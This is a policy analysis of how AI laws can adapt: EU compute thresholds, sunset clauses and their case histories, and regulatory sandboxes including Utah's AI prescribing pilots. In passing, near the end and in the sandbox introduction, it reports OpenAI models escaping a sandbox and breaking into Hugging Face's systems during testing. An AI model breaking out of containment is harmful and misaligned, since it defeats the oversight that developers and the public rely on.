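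Kaplan's evidence weighs most against a threshold of 10^26, which the EU considered in 2023 and several American proposals use. It does not show that any leading Claude model falls below 10^25, so the EU's current threshold may still cover them all. Kaplan also described only one company's models, and Anthropic chose what to disclose. But under any compute threshold, a regulator that relied on outside estimates could misclassify a model, so it needs the developer's own records.

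Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That claim covers the compute used in all of a laboratory's experiments, whereas the EU counts what goes into one model. The largest laboratories may therefore deserve closer attention even when no single model uses much compute. The July version of the American FRONTIER Act partly follows this idea, since it sorts the bigger developers by revenue and AI spending.

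Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, warned that more efficient algorithms could undermine the threshold. They also expected companies to split a model into several products, each trained to just below it. They were wrong that the Act had no way to update the threshold, but they suggested criteria that would force regulators to revisit it, and the Act still has no such criteria.

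### Schrepel's study of eight digital laws

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares the texts of eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Chips Act. Its fourteen criteria fall into four groups: how regulators monitor a law's effects, what prompts a change, how officials can make one, and which institutions learn from experience and propose improvements.

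About three quarters of the laws require regulators to collect data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act provides anything like continuous monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Two of the eight laws require companies to report in a format that computers can process. In six, the only condition for revising the law is a phrase such as "where appropriate". When a law requires reviews, they usually take place every three to five years.

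Under all eight laws, the Commission decides whether to start a change. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Only the Commission can adopt a delegated act. In the AI Act, a board of national representatives can recommend amendments and the scientific panel can send alerts, but neither can force the Commission to act. During the argument over the threshold, governments and experts had been urging a change, but Parliament and the Council had no draft to approve or reject.

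Schrepel counts the AI Act among the more adaptive laws because it has annual reviews, some indicators and several expert bodies. Yet the first substantial change to it, the 2026 amendment, went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Schrepel's study records which tools the laws contain but not how often anyone has used them, so it cannot show that laws with more of these tools change faster or better. It also wrongly states that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act but not remove them, although Article 7 allows both.

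He proposes four principles for laws that expect to change:

- **Modular rules.** Lawmakers should separate lasting principles, such as the protection of fundamental rights, from technical details that officials can update. The AI Act does this in part, but its definition of an AI system can change only through a new law.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Regulators should receive incident reports and performance data in a standard digital format as events happen, instead of waiting for written reports.
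- **Several triggers.** More institutions should be able to start a review, and measurable conditions should make some reviews compulsory.
- **Shared memory.** Expert bodies should record why officials changed a rule and what happened, and a coordinating board should compare experience across different laws.

The third principle is the most relevant to the threshold. Schrepel suggests that governments representing at least 35% of the EU's population should be able to demand a review. France and Germany together have about 34%, so even they would have needed another government's support. A measurable trigger might require a review once three models below the threshold matched the best models above it. The Commission would still decide what to change, but it could no longer put off the decision.

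### Legal certainty and democratic control

A company that starts a long training run wants to know which duties will apply to the finished model. If the Commission can move the threshold at any time, those duties may change before the run ends. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that adaptive rules in general carry this risk, as well as the risk that regulators come to serve the companies they supervise. The threshold is a clear target for lobbyists because changing one number can relieve a company of costly duties.

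Schrepel replies that EU courts require people to be able to know their obligations precisely, but allow those obligations to change. Published triggers and procedures would make changes easier to predict. The objection period also helps, because companies see the final text at least three months before it normally takes effect. His argument is weaker for the current AI Act, because companies can see the procedure but not what would lead the Commission to start it. Rules that only a new law can change have not been stable either, as the 2026 amendment showed.

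The democratic objection is about who makes political choices. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, finds that flexible amendment helps the AI Act last, but worries about constant changes without parliamentary debate. He also worries that industry-dominated standards bodies decide questions about fundamental rights in technical language.

Parliament sometimes debates delegated acts. In July 2022 it voted on an objection to the rules on gas and nuclear power, which failed by 278 votes to 328. In 2019 the Council unanimously vetoed a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. But a delegated act that members ignore takes effect without a vote.

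How much this matters depends on the change. Updating the format of a technical document needs little debate. But the Commission could also use a delegated act to remove recruitment tools from the high-risk list if it found that they no longer posed a significant risk, which would take away protections that Parliament and the Council voted to give job applicants. Parliament could stop this only if it noticed in time and assembled 361 votes. Requiring an impact assessment, and a vote on any change that removes protection, would address much of the objection but slow updates somewhat.

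### The Code of Practice and California's yearly review

The EU can also change what the law requires in practice without amending it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts wrote it using comments from about a thousand participants and finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

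The drafters of a code can revise it without giving Parliament and the Council three months to object. This makes a code useful for details that change quickly, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. However, a code cannot determine which models have systemic risk, so revising it would not bring the model in the example under the stricter duties. It also cannot create new obligations, and a developer that refuses to sign it may show compliance in some other way.

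The European Parliament's research service points out that following the Code gives companies less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because only standards bring a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and the first one for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared that month, 18 months late. The 2024 Act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that option, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

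California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a review of its definitions every year but leaves any changes to the legislature. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers need updating, and it makes recommendations to the legislature. Among other things, it must weigh whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply.

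California's officials must review their threshold every year, while the Commission can put off reviewing its own indefinitely. But California's officials cannot change the number themselves, even if they find it badly out of date. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations. If the department recommends a lower threshold, lawmakers will still have to pass a bill and the governor will have to sign it.

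## Sunset clauses: laws that expire unless renewed

The AI Act's compute threshold stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires if lawmakers do nothing.

### How an expiry date changes the vote

An ordinary American statute stays in force unless its opponents win the votes to repeal it, so it survives if the House wants to keep it and the Senate does not. If the law has a sunset clause, the same disagreement ends it on the sunset date, because its supporters need the House, the Senate and the president to renew it.

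A review clause, like the one in the AI Act, does not change that balance. Even after a damning evaluation, the law's opponents still have to get it changed.

Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish sunset clauses that end a law automatically from those that require the legislature to vote for or against continuing it. They say legislatures mostly use sunset clauses for extraordinary or controversial measures, such as terrorism laws and COVID restrictions.

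### Romano's remedy for crisis laws

To remedy the flaws that her iron law predicts, Roberta Romano proposes in *Regulating in the Dark* that crisis laws expire after five or six years. By then, she argues, people should understand what caused the crisis and what the law has done.

An expiry date alone would not produce a serious review, because legislators have more urgent business and could renew the law without looking at it. Romano therefore sets four further conditions:

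1. The law states the criteria for judging it. For Dodd-Frank, one would be whether banks had become safer, and another whether loans to small businesses had become more expensive.
2. Congress and the president appoint a panel of independent experts for that particular law, with the power to demand information from agencies and firms.
3. The panel has enough money, perhaps from a fee on the industry.
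4. Committees have a fixed time to consider the panel's advice to renew, revise or repeal. If they do nothing, the advice goes to a vote of the full House and Senate anyway.

Romano adapted this procedure from Stephen Breyer, who proposed it before he joined the Supreme Court. Breyer liked the compulsory vote but rejected the expiry date, because a minority in Congress could then destroy a programme that most members supported. For instance, senators could block the renewal with a filibuster, which normally takes 60 of 100 votes to end. Under his plan, a programme would continue if Congress failed to adopt the recommendation. Romano keeps the expiry date and suggests limiting debate on the renewal, as the Senate does for certain budget bills.

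With a five-year sunset, Dodd-Frank would have come up for renewal in July 2015, when Republicans controlled both chambers and Obama was still president. Opponents could have ended the whole act by voting against renewal, and Obama could not have saved it with a veto. Without a sunset, they had to wait until 2018 for a partial rollback. Sarbanes-Oxley better supports Romano's case for sunsets. A five-year sunset would have brought it up for renewal in July 2007, three years before Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from its costly internal control audits.

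John Coffee, Romano's main critic, expects the financial industry to dominate any review held after the public has lost interest. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all year round, that businesses often disagree with one another, and that congressional hearings are more open than agency rule-making. She is probably right about the hearings. But under a sunset clause, the unions, pension funds and trial lawyers would have to win a new vote to keep the rules they already had.

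Congress rarely adopts sunsets for crisis laws. Romano thinks legislators dislike handing control of their work to a future Congress, especially when a law bears their names. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 was an exception. It was the administration's bill, and enough members of both parties were uneasy about its surveillance powers that leaders needed to offer a sunset in return for their support.

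### Objections, and the case for temporary law

Renewal can become routine. Many American tax breaks have expiry dates, but Congress renews them so regularly that people call them "extenders". Each renewal is also another occasion for lobbying. Romano cites scholars who disagree about how expiry dates affect spending by interest groups. Some expect groups to pay less for a law that may expire, while others expect them to pay again every time it comes up for renewal.

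Investors may also hesitate if they cannot tell which rules will apply in five years. Romano does not find this convincing for finance, where firms rarely plan that far ahead, though she accepts that drug research is different. Her example is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a regulator that Congress created in 1974 with an expiry date and renewed many times while the industry kept inventing new products. But few traders can have expected it to close. Its authorisation ran out in 2013, and it carried on because Congress kept funding it.

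In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) questions whether permanent laws provide more certainty. She suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more reliable in the long run. She pairs sunsets with experimental legislation, which applies a rule for a fixed period and on a small scale so that lawmakers can see how it works. Romano makes a similar pairing. Experiments give lawmakers evidence to consider when a sunset obliges them to review a law.

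Ranchordás's *The Innovation State* (2015), a summary of her conference paper, recommends experimenting in favour of innovation when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety, a limit that matters for AI. Her *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) is more critical of how governments run the experiments. It argues that poor design limits their internal validity, so nobody can be sure the rule caused the result. A legislature deciding whether to renew a law therefore learns little from such a trial.

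### Five laws with expiry dates

| Law | First expiry date | Extensions | Main changes on the way | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, surveillance powers | 31 December 2005 | 9 for the power to demand records | Congress made most powers permanent in 2006 and ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015 | Last temporary powers lapsed in March 2020 |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | March 2022 | None for the whole act; six more months for a few provisions | Ministers ended some powers early | Temporary powers expired in 2022 |
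| EU COVID certificate | 30 June 2022 | 1 | More types of test counted | Expired on 30 June 2023 |
| EU privacy exemption for detecting child abuse material | 3 August 2024 | 1, then a new law after a lapse | Common reporting rules; encrypted messages excluded | In force until 3 April 2028 |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | 30 September 2025 | 3 | No substantive reform | Due to expire on 11 December 2026 |

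President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It set a new expiry date for the other two and for a third power, from a 2004 law. One of these three let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

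Congress extended the records power four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. Most Americans did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect details of phone calls across the country, because a secret court had approved the practice. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in June 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Senate leaders could not pass another extension without changes. The power lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Obama signed a law that restored it but ended bulk collection. The sunset had done little while the practice was secret, but after Snowden's disclosure it meant that supporters of the old programme had to accept reform or lose the power altogether.

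The final lapse was less deliberate. In May 2020 the Senate passed a renewal with extra privacy protections, but the House dropped it after President Trump threatened a veto. The powers can now be used only for investigations that began, or offences committed, before they expired.

The UK's Coronavirus Act let ministers restrict gatherings, detain potentially infectious people and relax many administrative rules. It was set to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. MPs approved them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. They could only accept or reject the powers as a whole. Ministers ended some of the powers early, and most of the rest expired on time. But the government imposed its lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health act, so the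 two-year limit did not apply to the restrictions that affected people most.

The EU's COVID certificate showed whether a traveller had been vaccinated, recently recovered or tested negative. The law creating it applied for one year from 1 July 2021. Parliament and the Council extended it once, and it expired in June 2023, after the World Health Organization (WHO) had ended the global emergency. The WHO then adopted the technology for its own system. There was no serious fight over the expiry of either pandemic law, probably because the problem had faded and few people wanted to keep the powers.

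### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

The other two laws deal with problems that do not fade. In December 2020, EU rules protecting the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging apps and web-based email. Companies that voluntarily scanned messages for child abuse images then lacked a clear legal basis. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, says reports from EU-based services fell by 58% in 18 weeks during that period. In July 2021 the EU adopted a three-year exemption to allow the scanning while lawmakers negotiated a permanent law.

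The negotiations took much longer. In April 2024 the Council completed an extension to 3 April 2026 that also required companies to report comparable statistics, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The Commission then proposed another extension. Parliament wanted a shorter one, to August 2027, with narrower scanning and judicial approval. Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March 2026 members of Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

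The Council revived the proposal in July by sending it to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, the Council's text becomes law unless an absolute majority of members, 360 at the time, votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). That was three more votes than had ended the exemption in March, but 46 too few to reject the text. Enough members did vote to exclude messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The Council accepted that change on 23 July, according to its *Voting result* (2026), and the new exemption took effect on 31 July.

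The gap lasted almost four months. Agence Europe reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had announced they would keep scanning, so this gap probably disrupted detection less than the earlier one, but it exposed the companies to lawsuits. Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’*, quotes lawyers who said the companies were in a "gray area" between child protection and privacy.

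Because of the deadlock, child-safety groups lost a legal basis for finding abuse, while people who objected to scanning regained the ordinary confidentiality of their messages. By late September negotiators still had no deal on mass scanning in the permanent law, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of Parliament, campaigns against the scanning and welcomed the result. If the talks fail again, the same choice will return in April 2028.

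### Short extensions of a US cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. Congress passed it in December 2015, and most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Government funding ran out the same day, and the act lapsed along with Medicare's telehealth waivers. It has since lapsed a second time (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In September 2026, a stopgap spending bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

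The Trump administration and industry want a long renewal, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, insists that the renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In November business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December, three days before the act was due to expire, the House introduced another stopgap extension (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Democrats will control the committee from January, which may end the stalemate.

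The uncertainty does harm even when Congress meets the deadline. In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State calls short renewals "counterproductive" to the free flow of information about threats. A company may be reluctant to build a sharing system around legal protection that lasts only ten weeks.

This is close to what Breyer feared. The administration and much of industry support the act, and the dispute is over what to attach to it. The expiry date has given opponents of a clean renewal leverage, but it has not produced a careful review. The act met only one of Romano's conditions, the expiry date. It had no independent panel and no guaranteed vote on the panel's advice.

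### How often sunset laws lapse

Nobody appears to have measured the lapse rate across a large and representative set of laws. The five above are a poor sample, because three of them are well known partly for lapsing. Even defining a lapse is difficult, because an expiry date has little effect if Congress keeps funding the programme. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, Congress provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for programmes whose authorisations had expired.

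American states have the longest record with sunset laws. Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and 35 states soon had laws that put agencies up for periodic review. Romano reads the early studies as favourable on balance. Reviews improved some agencies and abolished others, though no major ones. Several states later dropped the reviews because their part-time legislators lacked time for them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes research on their effectiveness as mixed. Because the state evidence concerns agencies, it offers little guidance on how often a temporary rule for companies would be renewed.

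### Bans on state AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, Congress also considered expiry dates for bans on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. At the end of June two senators negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, but the compromise collapsed. The Senate then voted almost unanimously to drop the ban. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ban covering only state laws on developing AI models. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the same draft would have extended the cybersecurity act through fiscal 2035.

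A temporary ban on state rules resembles a sunset clause, but when it expires, states can regulate again, whereas the expiry of a restriction on companies removes regulation.

| What expires | If Congress is deadlocked | Who needs a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction on companies | Companies are free of it | People who want the protection |
| A ban on state restrictions | States can regulate again | Companies that want to keep the ban |

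Unlike a permanent ban, an expiring ban on state AI laws gives AI companies a reason to seek a federal standard before it ends, since they may otherwise face many different state laws. A three-year term also suits developers' planning fairly well, because they can train and sell several models in that time.

States would not have regained their position as soon as the ban expired, however. The draft would have stopped them from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If the ban had begun on 1 January 2027, states could have enforced their suspended laws again from January 2030, but they could only then have started work on laws to deal with new dangers. California's frontier law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's will take effect about a year after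 signing. A new state law might not have applied until 2031, four years after the ban began.

A ban can also outlast its original expiry date. In 1998 Congress barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times, once after it had lapsed for more than a year, and made it permanent in 2016. By then an industry that had grown under the ban had strong reasons to defend it. A temporary rule can help to create the interests that make it hard to end, which is a milder form of Collingridge's problem.

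The consequences of a mistake also differ. Companies can usually launch their products once a needless restriction expires, although patients or customers may have lost something by waiting. When a mistaken ban on state restrictions expires, harm that states might have prevented cannot be undone. Strong duties in federal law would reduce that risk. The 2025 proposal lacked such duties, so it would have left the gap open for its whole term.

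### What three years means for AI

Suppose Congress had passed the three-year ban on 4 June 2023, exactly three years before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. GPT-4 was less than three months old at the time. California could not have passed its frontier law in September 2025, so Congress would have had no state laws to borrow from in the summer of 2026. The ban would have expired eight days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

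AI can change a great deal before a law expires. If some ability of AI models doubles every six months, it becomes 64 times as great in three years. If it doubles every four months, it becomes 512 times as great in the same period. Over ten years, doubling every six months makes it about a million times as great. Such a trend may not last a decade, but legislators who choose a ten-year term are assuming that their judgement will hold through changes nobody can foresee.

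The review takes up part of the term. In the example that runs from January 2027 to January 2030, suppose an expert panel needs a year and Congress then needs six months to debate and vote. The panel must start by July 2028, so much of its evidence would be 18 months old when the ban expired. With a six-month doubling time, the ability it studied would have grown eightfold since the panel started. Romano's five or six years would allow even more time for surprises, though she chose that interval for banks.

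If the ban had a much shorter term, such as one year, lawmakers would be arguing about its renewal almost as soon as it began, and Congress already struggles to renew even the uncontroversial cybersecurity act on time. One alternative is to keep the three-year limit but end the ban early if a measurable condition is met, for example if the federal regulator has not issued safety standards within 18 months. Companies would need notice before state duties applied to them, which was the difficulty with the Commission's proposed trigger for the AI Act. But they would know this deadline in advance, and they would have a reason to want the federal standards finished on time.

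## Regulatory sandboxes: testing products and rules on a small scale

Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, can give lawmakers evidence that a sunset clause does not. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first one in 2015 and admitted its first firms in November 2016. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that sandboxes have since spread to more than 70 jurisdictions. These are legal arrangements, unlike the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, which was a closed computer environment.

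### From application to exit

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe four steps in the British scheme:

1. **Application.** A firm presents a new financial product, a plan for testing it and safeguards for customers.
2. **Selection.** The FCA looks for products that are genuinely new, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. It accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied to the first five rounds.
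3. **Testing.** A case officer helps the firm design the test and obtain authorisation. The firm then offers the product to a limited number of customers for six months and reports regularly.
4. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation.

Sandboxes can offer a company advice, relaxed rules or protection from fines, and people often confuse the three. Advice helps the company obey the existing law. Relaxed rules let it do something that would otherwise be illegal. With protection from fines, the rule still applies, but the regulator doesn't fine the company for breaking it during the test. Schemes combine the three in very different ways.

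| | UK financial sandbox | EU AI Act sandboxes | Utah AI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A case officer for each firm | Guidance from the national authority | Reviewers ask for changes before approval |
| Relaxed rules | Some of the FCA's own rules, case by case | Very few; some public-interest projects may reuse personal data | Yes, state rules named in the agreement |
| Protection from fines | Case by case | Yes, if the firm follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Time to fix violations, or lower fines |
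| Length | Six months | Set in each firm's plan | 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months |

None of the three stops a customer from suing a firm that has harmed them.

### What the British evidence covers

Cornelli and colleagues studied whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. They followed 56 firms, quarter by quarter, from 2014 to mid-2019, and compared those already in the sandbox with those the FCA admitted later. Both groups had passed the same selection. Comparing admitted firms with all others would have been misleading, because the FCA had picked the more innovative ones.

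In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more than firms still waiting to enter. The chance that a firm would raise any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6%. Most of the effect came in the first year, and it faded after about two years.

The researchers also matched 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, location, industry and stage of development. The estimated gain was almost the same, at 15.1%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, compared with about 60% of the others. Sandbox firms were also more likely to obtain patents.

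The 15% figure is imprecise because it depends partly on whether the money is counted in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The unit matters because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. Two statistical methods designed for data with many zeros gave similar results, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

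The difference in survival is weaker evidence because the matched firms had not passed the FCA's selection. The regulator may have chosen firms that were more likely to last. It does not publish the names of firms it rejected, so researchers cannot compare the admitted firms with those that narrowly missed out. Firms may also apply when they are ready to expand and would have raised money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues accept that entry was not random.

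The gains were larger for young and small firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Firms also raised more from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a company. These results suggest that supervision reassured investors and that the case officers' advice saved firms money.

The study did not measure whether customers got better or safer products, because the researchers had no systematic data on customers and thought it too early to judge. They also did not test whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found benefits for the industry beyond the admitted firms, but not specifically for its customers.

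### The AI Act's sandboxes

The AI Act is the first EU law to require governments to set up sandboxes. Each country must run at least one or share one with others, and since the 2026 amendment it has until August 2027 to do so.

The recruitment toolmaker from the earlier examples could use a sandbox before selling its product. It would agree a plan with the national authority, setting out what to test, how, for how long and with what safeguards. The authority might then tell it whether its training data were representative enough, which was unclear because the technical standards were late. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can show to certifiers and regulators as evidence that it complies.

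If the toolmaker follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, regulators cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act during the test. A job applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected could still claim damages. The protection extends to other laws, such as privacy law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies fear sandboxes won't protect them from penalties under laws such as the Medical Device Regulation.

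The Commission must set common rules for all the sandboxes through an implementing act. It published a draft in December 2025, 16 months after the AI Act entered into force and eight months before the original deadline. The draft would admit only AI systems that are not yet on the market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Small firms would take part for free, while authorities could recover their costs from larger firms, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* notes. A later addition to the article on these rules requires them to also cover the role of data-protection authorities and cooperation between countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*.

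EU governments have been slow to set up AI sandboxes. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* cites an August 2025 survey that found a working AI Act sandbox in only one of the 27 member states, Spain. Five countries were setting theirs up and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review still counted only one working sandbox in May 2026. Without common rules, governments had to design the schemes, hire staff and train them on their own.

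The timetable also limits how much the sandboxes can help. Under the 2024 Act, the deadline for opening them was the day the duties for listed high-risk uses began. The deadline is now four months before those duties begin. If a sandbox opened on its deadline and a company entered that day for a six-month test, the length used in Britain, the company would finish two months after it had to comply.

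### What Spain produced

Spain adopted the rules for its sandbox in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, published guidelines based on this experience on how companies can meet the Act's requirements.

The guidelines appeared before most of the European standards and probably helped companies prepare. But they explain duties without changing them, and authorities outside Spain need not follow them. They also draw on twelve systems from companies that volunteered, which is a small basis for advising everyone else.

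National authorities must report every year to the EU's AI Office on incidents and lessons from their sandboxes. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, companies are supposed to produce test results, national authorities and EU bodies combine them, and the Commission can then issue a delegated act or propose a new law. The weakest step is combining the results. One company's result is too little evidence to justify changing a rule, but results from several countries are hard to combine if each country tests accuracy or bias differently. The researchers recommend shared technical facilities that run the same tests everywhere. That would make the evidence easier to compare, though the Commission would still decide whether to act on it.

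### Utah's acne prescriptions

In Utah's sandboxes, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with another state agency to loosen a rule for one company and one product. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the aim as learning what rules the state might need. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system can issue new prescriptions for acne.

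Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces. The AI rates the acne and recommends a treatment. It may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any time. Doctors' supervision loosens in stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported:

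| Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient can get it |
| Up to the 500th | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| After the 500th | A weekly sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that the middle stage would cover about 500 further patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions. Two doctors check each early prescription. To reach the middle stage, the AI must agree with them in at least 95% of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. The last stage requires a monthly check of at least 10% of cases. If a patient is severely injured, the system returns to full review by doctors.

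Checking this many cases can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000. The chance of no such mistake among the first 500 patients is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If the system later treats 2,000 patients a month, it will make about two such mistakes a month, and a 10% sample will include at least one of them only 19% of the time. After that, the state depends on patients, pharmacists and doctors to report problems. This is acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and visible, but much less so for heart drugs. The office says it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows. Utah Department of Commerce material on another pilot sets thresholds of over 98% agreement across 250 cases and then over 99% across 1,000.

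Doctors' agreement with the AI is also only a proxy for what patients care about. The pilot has no comparison group of similar patients who saw a doctor, so it cannot show whether skin improved more with the AI or with a doctor. Sofia Ranchordás has criticised government experiments for this kind of flaw.

An earlier Utah pilot met more resistance. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend it, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that they were still doing so in November. The state has also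 tightened the agreement. The system could originally apply to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, which could have included very few for some drugs. It now needs 250 for each group of drugs, and officials have removed two drugs from its list.

### Have the tests changed any rule?

Utah officials changed the terms of Doctronic's agreement after reviewing the company's pilot. The change binds only Doctronic, and the office that made it cannot alter state law.

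The most promising example of a wider change is a draft law on clinical AI that the office published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft requires a clinician to review every output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count. A system without that review could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and the company controlling it could face malpractice claims as a healthcare provider can.

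Nolla's system would therefore have to stay in the sandbox from its middle stage onwards, and a sandbox agreement can last three years at most, including extensions. Even if the pilot went well, the draft would give the company no permanent way to continue, so the legislature would have to create one. The acne pilot was seven weeks old when the draft appeared, so its results can hardly have influenced the draft. The renewal pilot had run for more than ten months, so its results may have influenced it, although doctors were still checking every case.

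Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots has a similar history. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records that the office made an agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers. The company would have 30 days to correct the app if it provided therapy that requires a licence. Lawmakers began their session the following month and passed the chatbot law with the office's support. They could use the office's research, but the test had produced little or no evidence by then.

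The delays behind Europe's 2026 amendment were visible without a sandbox. None of these AI schemes has clearly produced a finding that changed a general rule, but they are new, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

### Would a sandbox have seen the shocks coming?

Recent AI shocks challenge supporters' hope that regulators who watch products early can write rules before trouble arrives. OpenAI needed no permission to release ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no reason to apply to a sandbox. A test with a few hundred users would also have missed the main surprise, which was how many people wanted the product.

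A sandbox might still have exposed part of the problem. A toolmaker testing a recruitment product built on another company's language model would soon have run into duties it could not carry out. Governments might have found it harder to put off acting on a documented case than on the researchers' warnings of 2021.

Sandboxes would have missed the shocks of 2026 more completely. Grok was already on the market when its users began undressing women in photographs, so the Commission's draft rules would have excluded it from a sandbox. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview emerged while the company was developing the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. A regulator supervising 12 recruitment or medical systems in Spain would not have discovered any of these events through that work.

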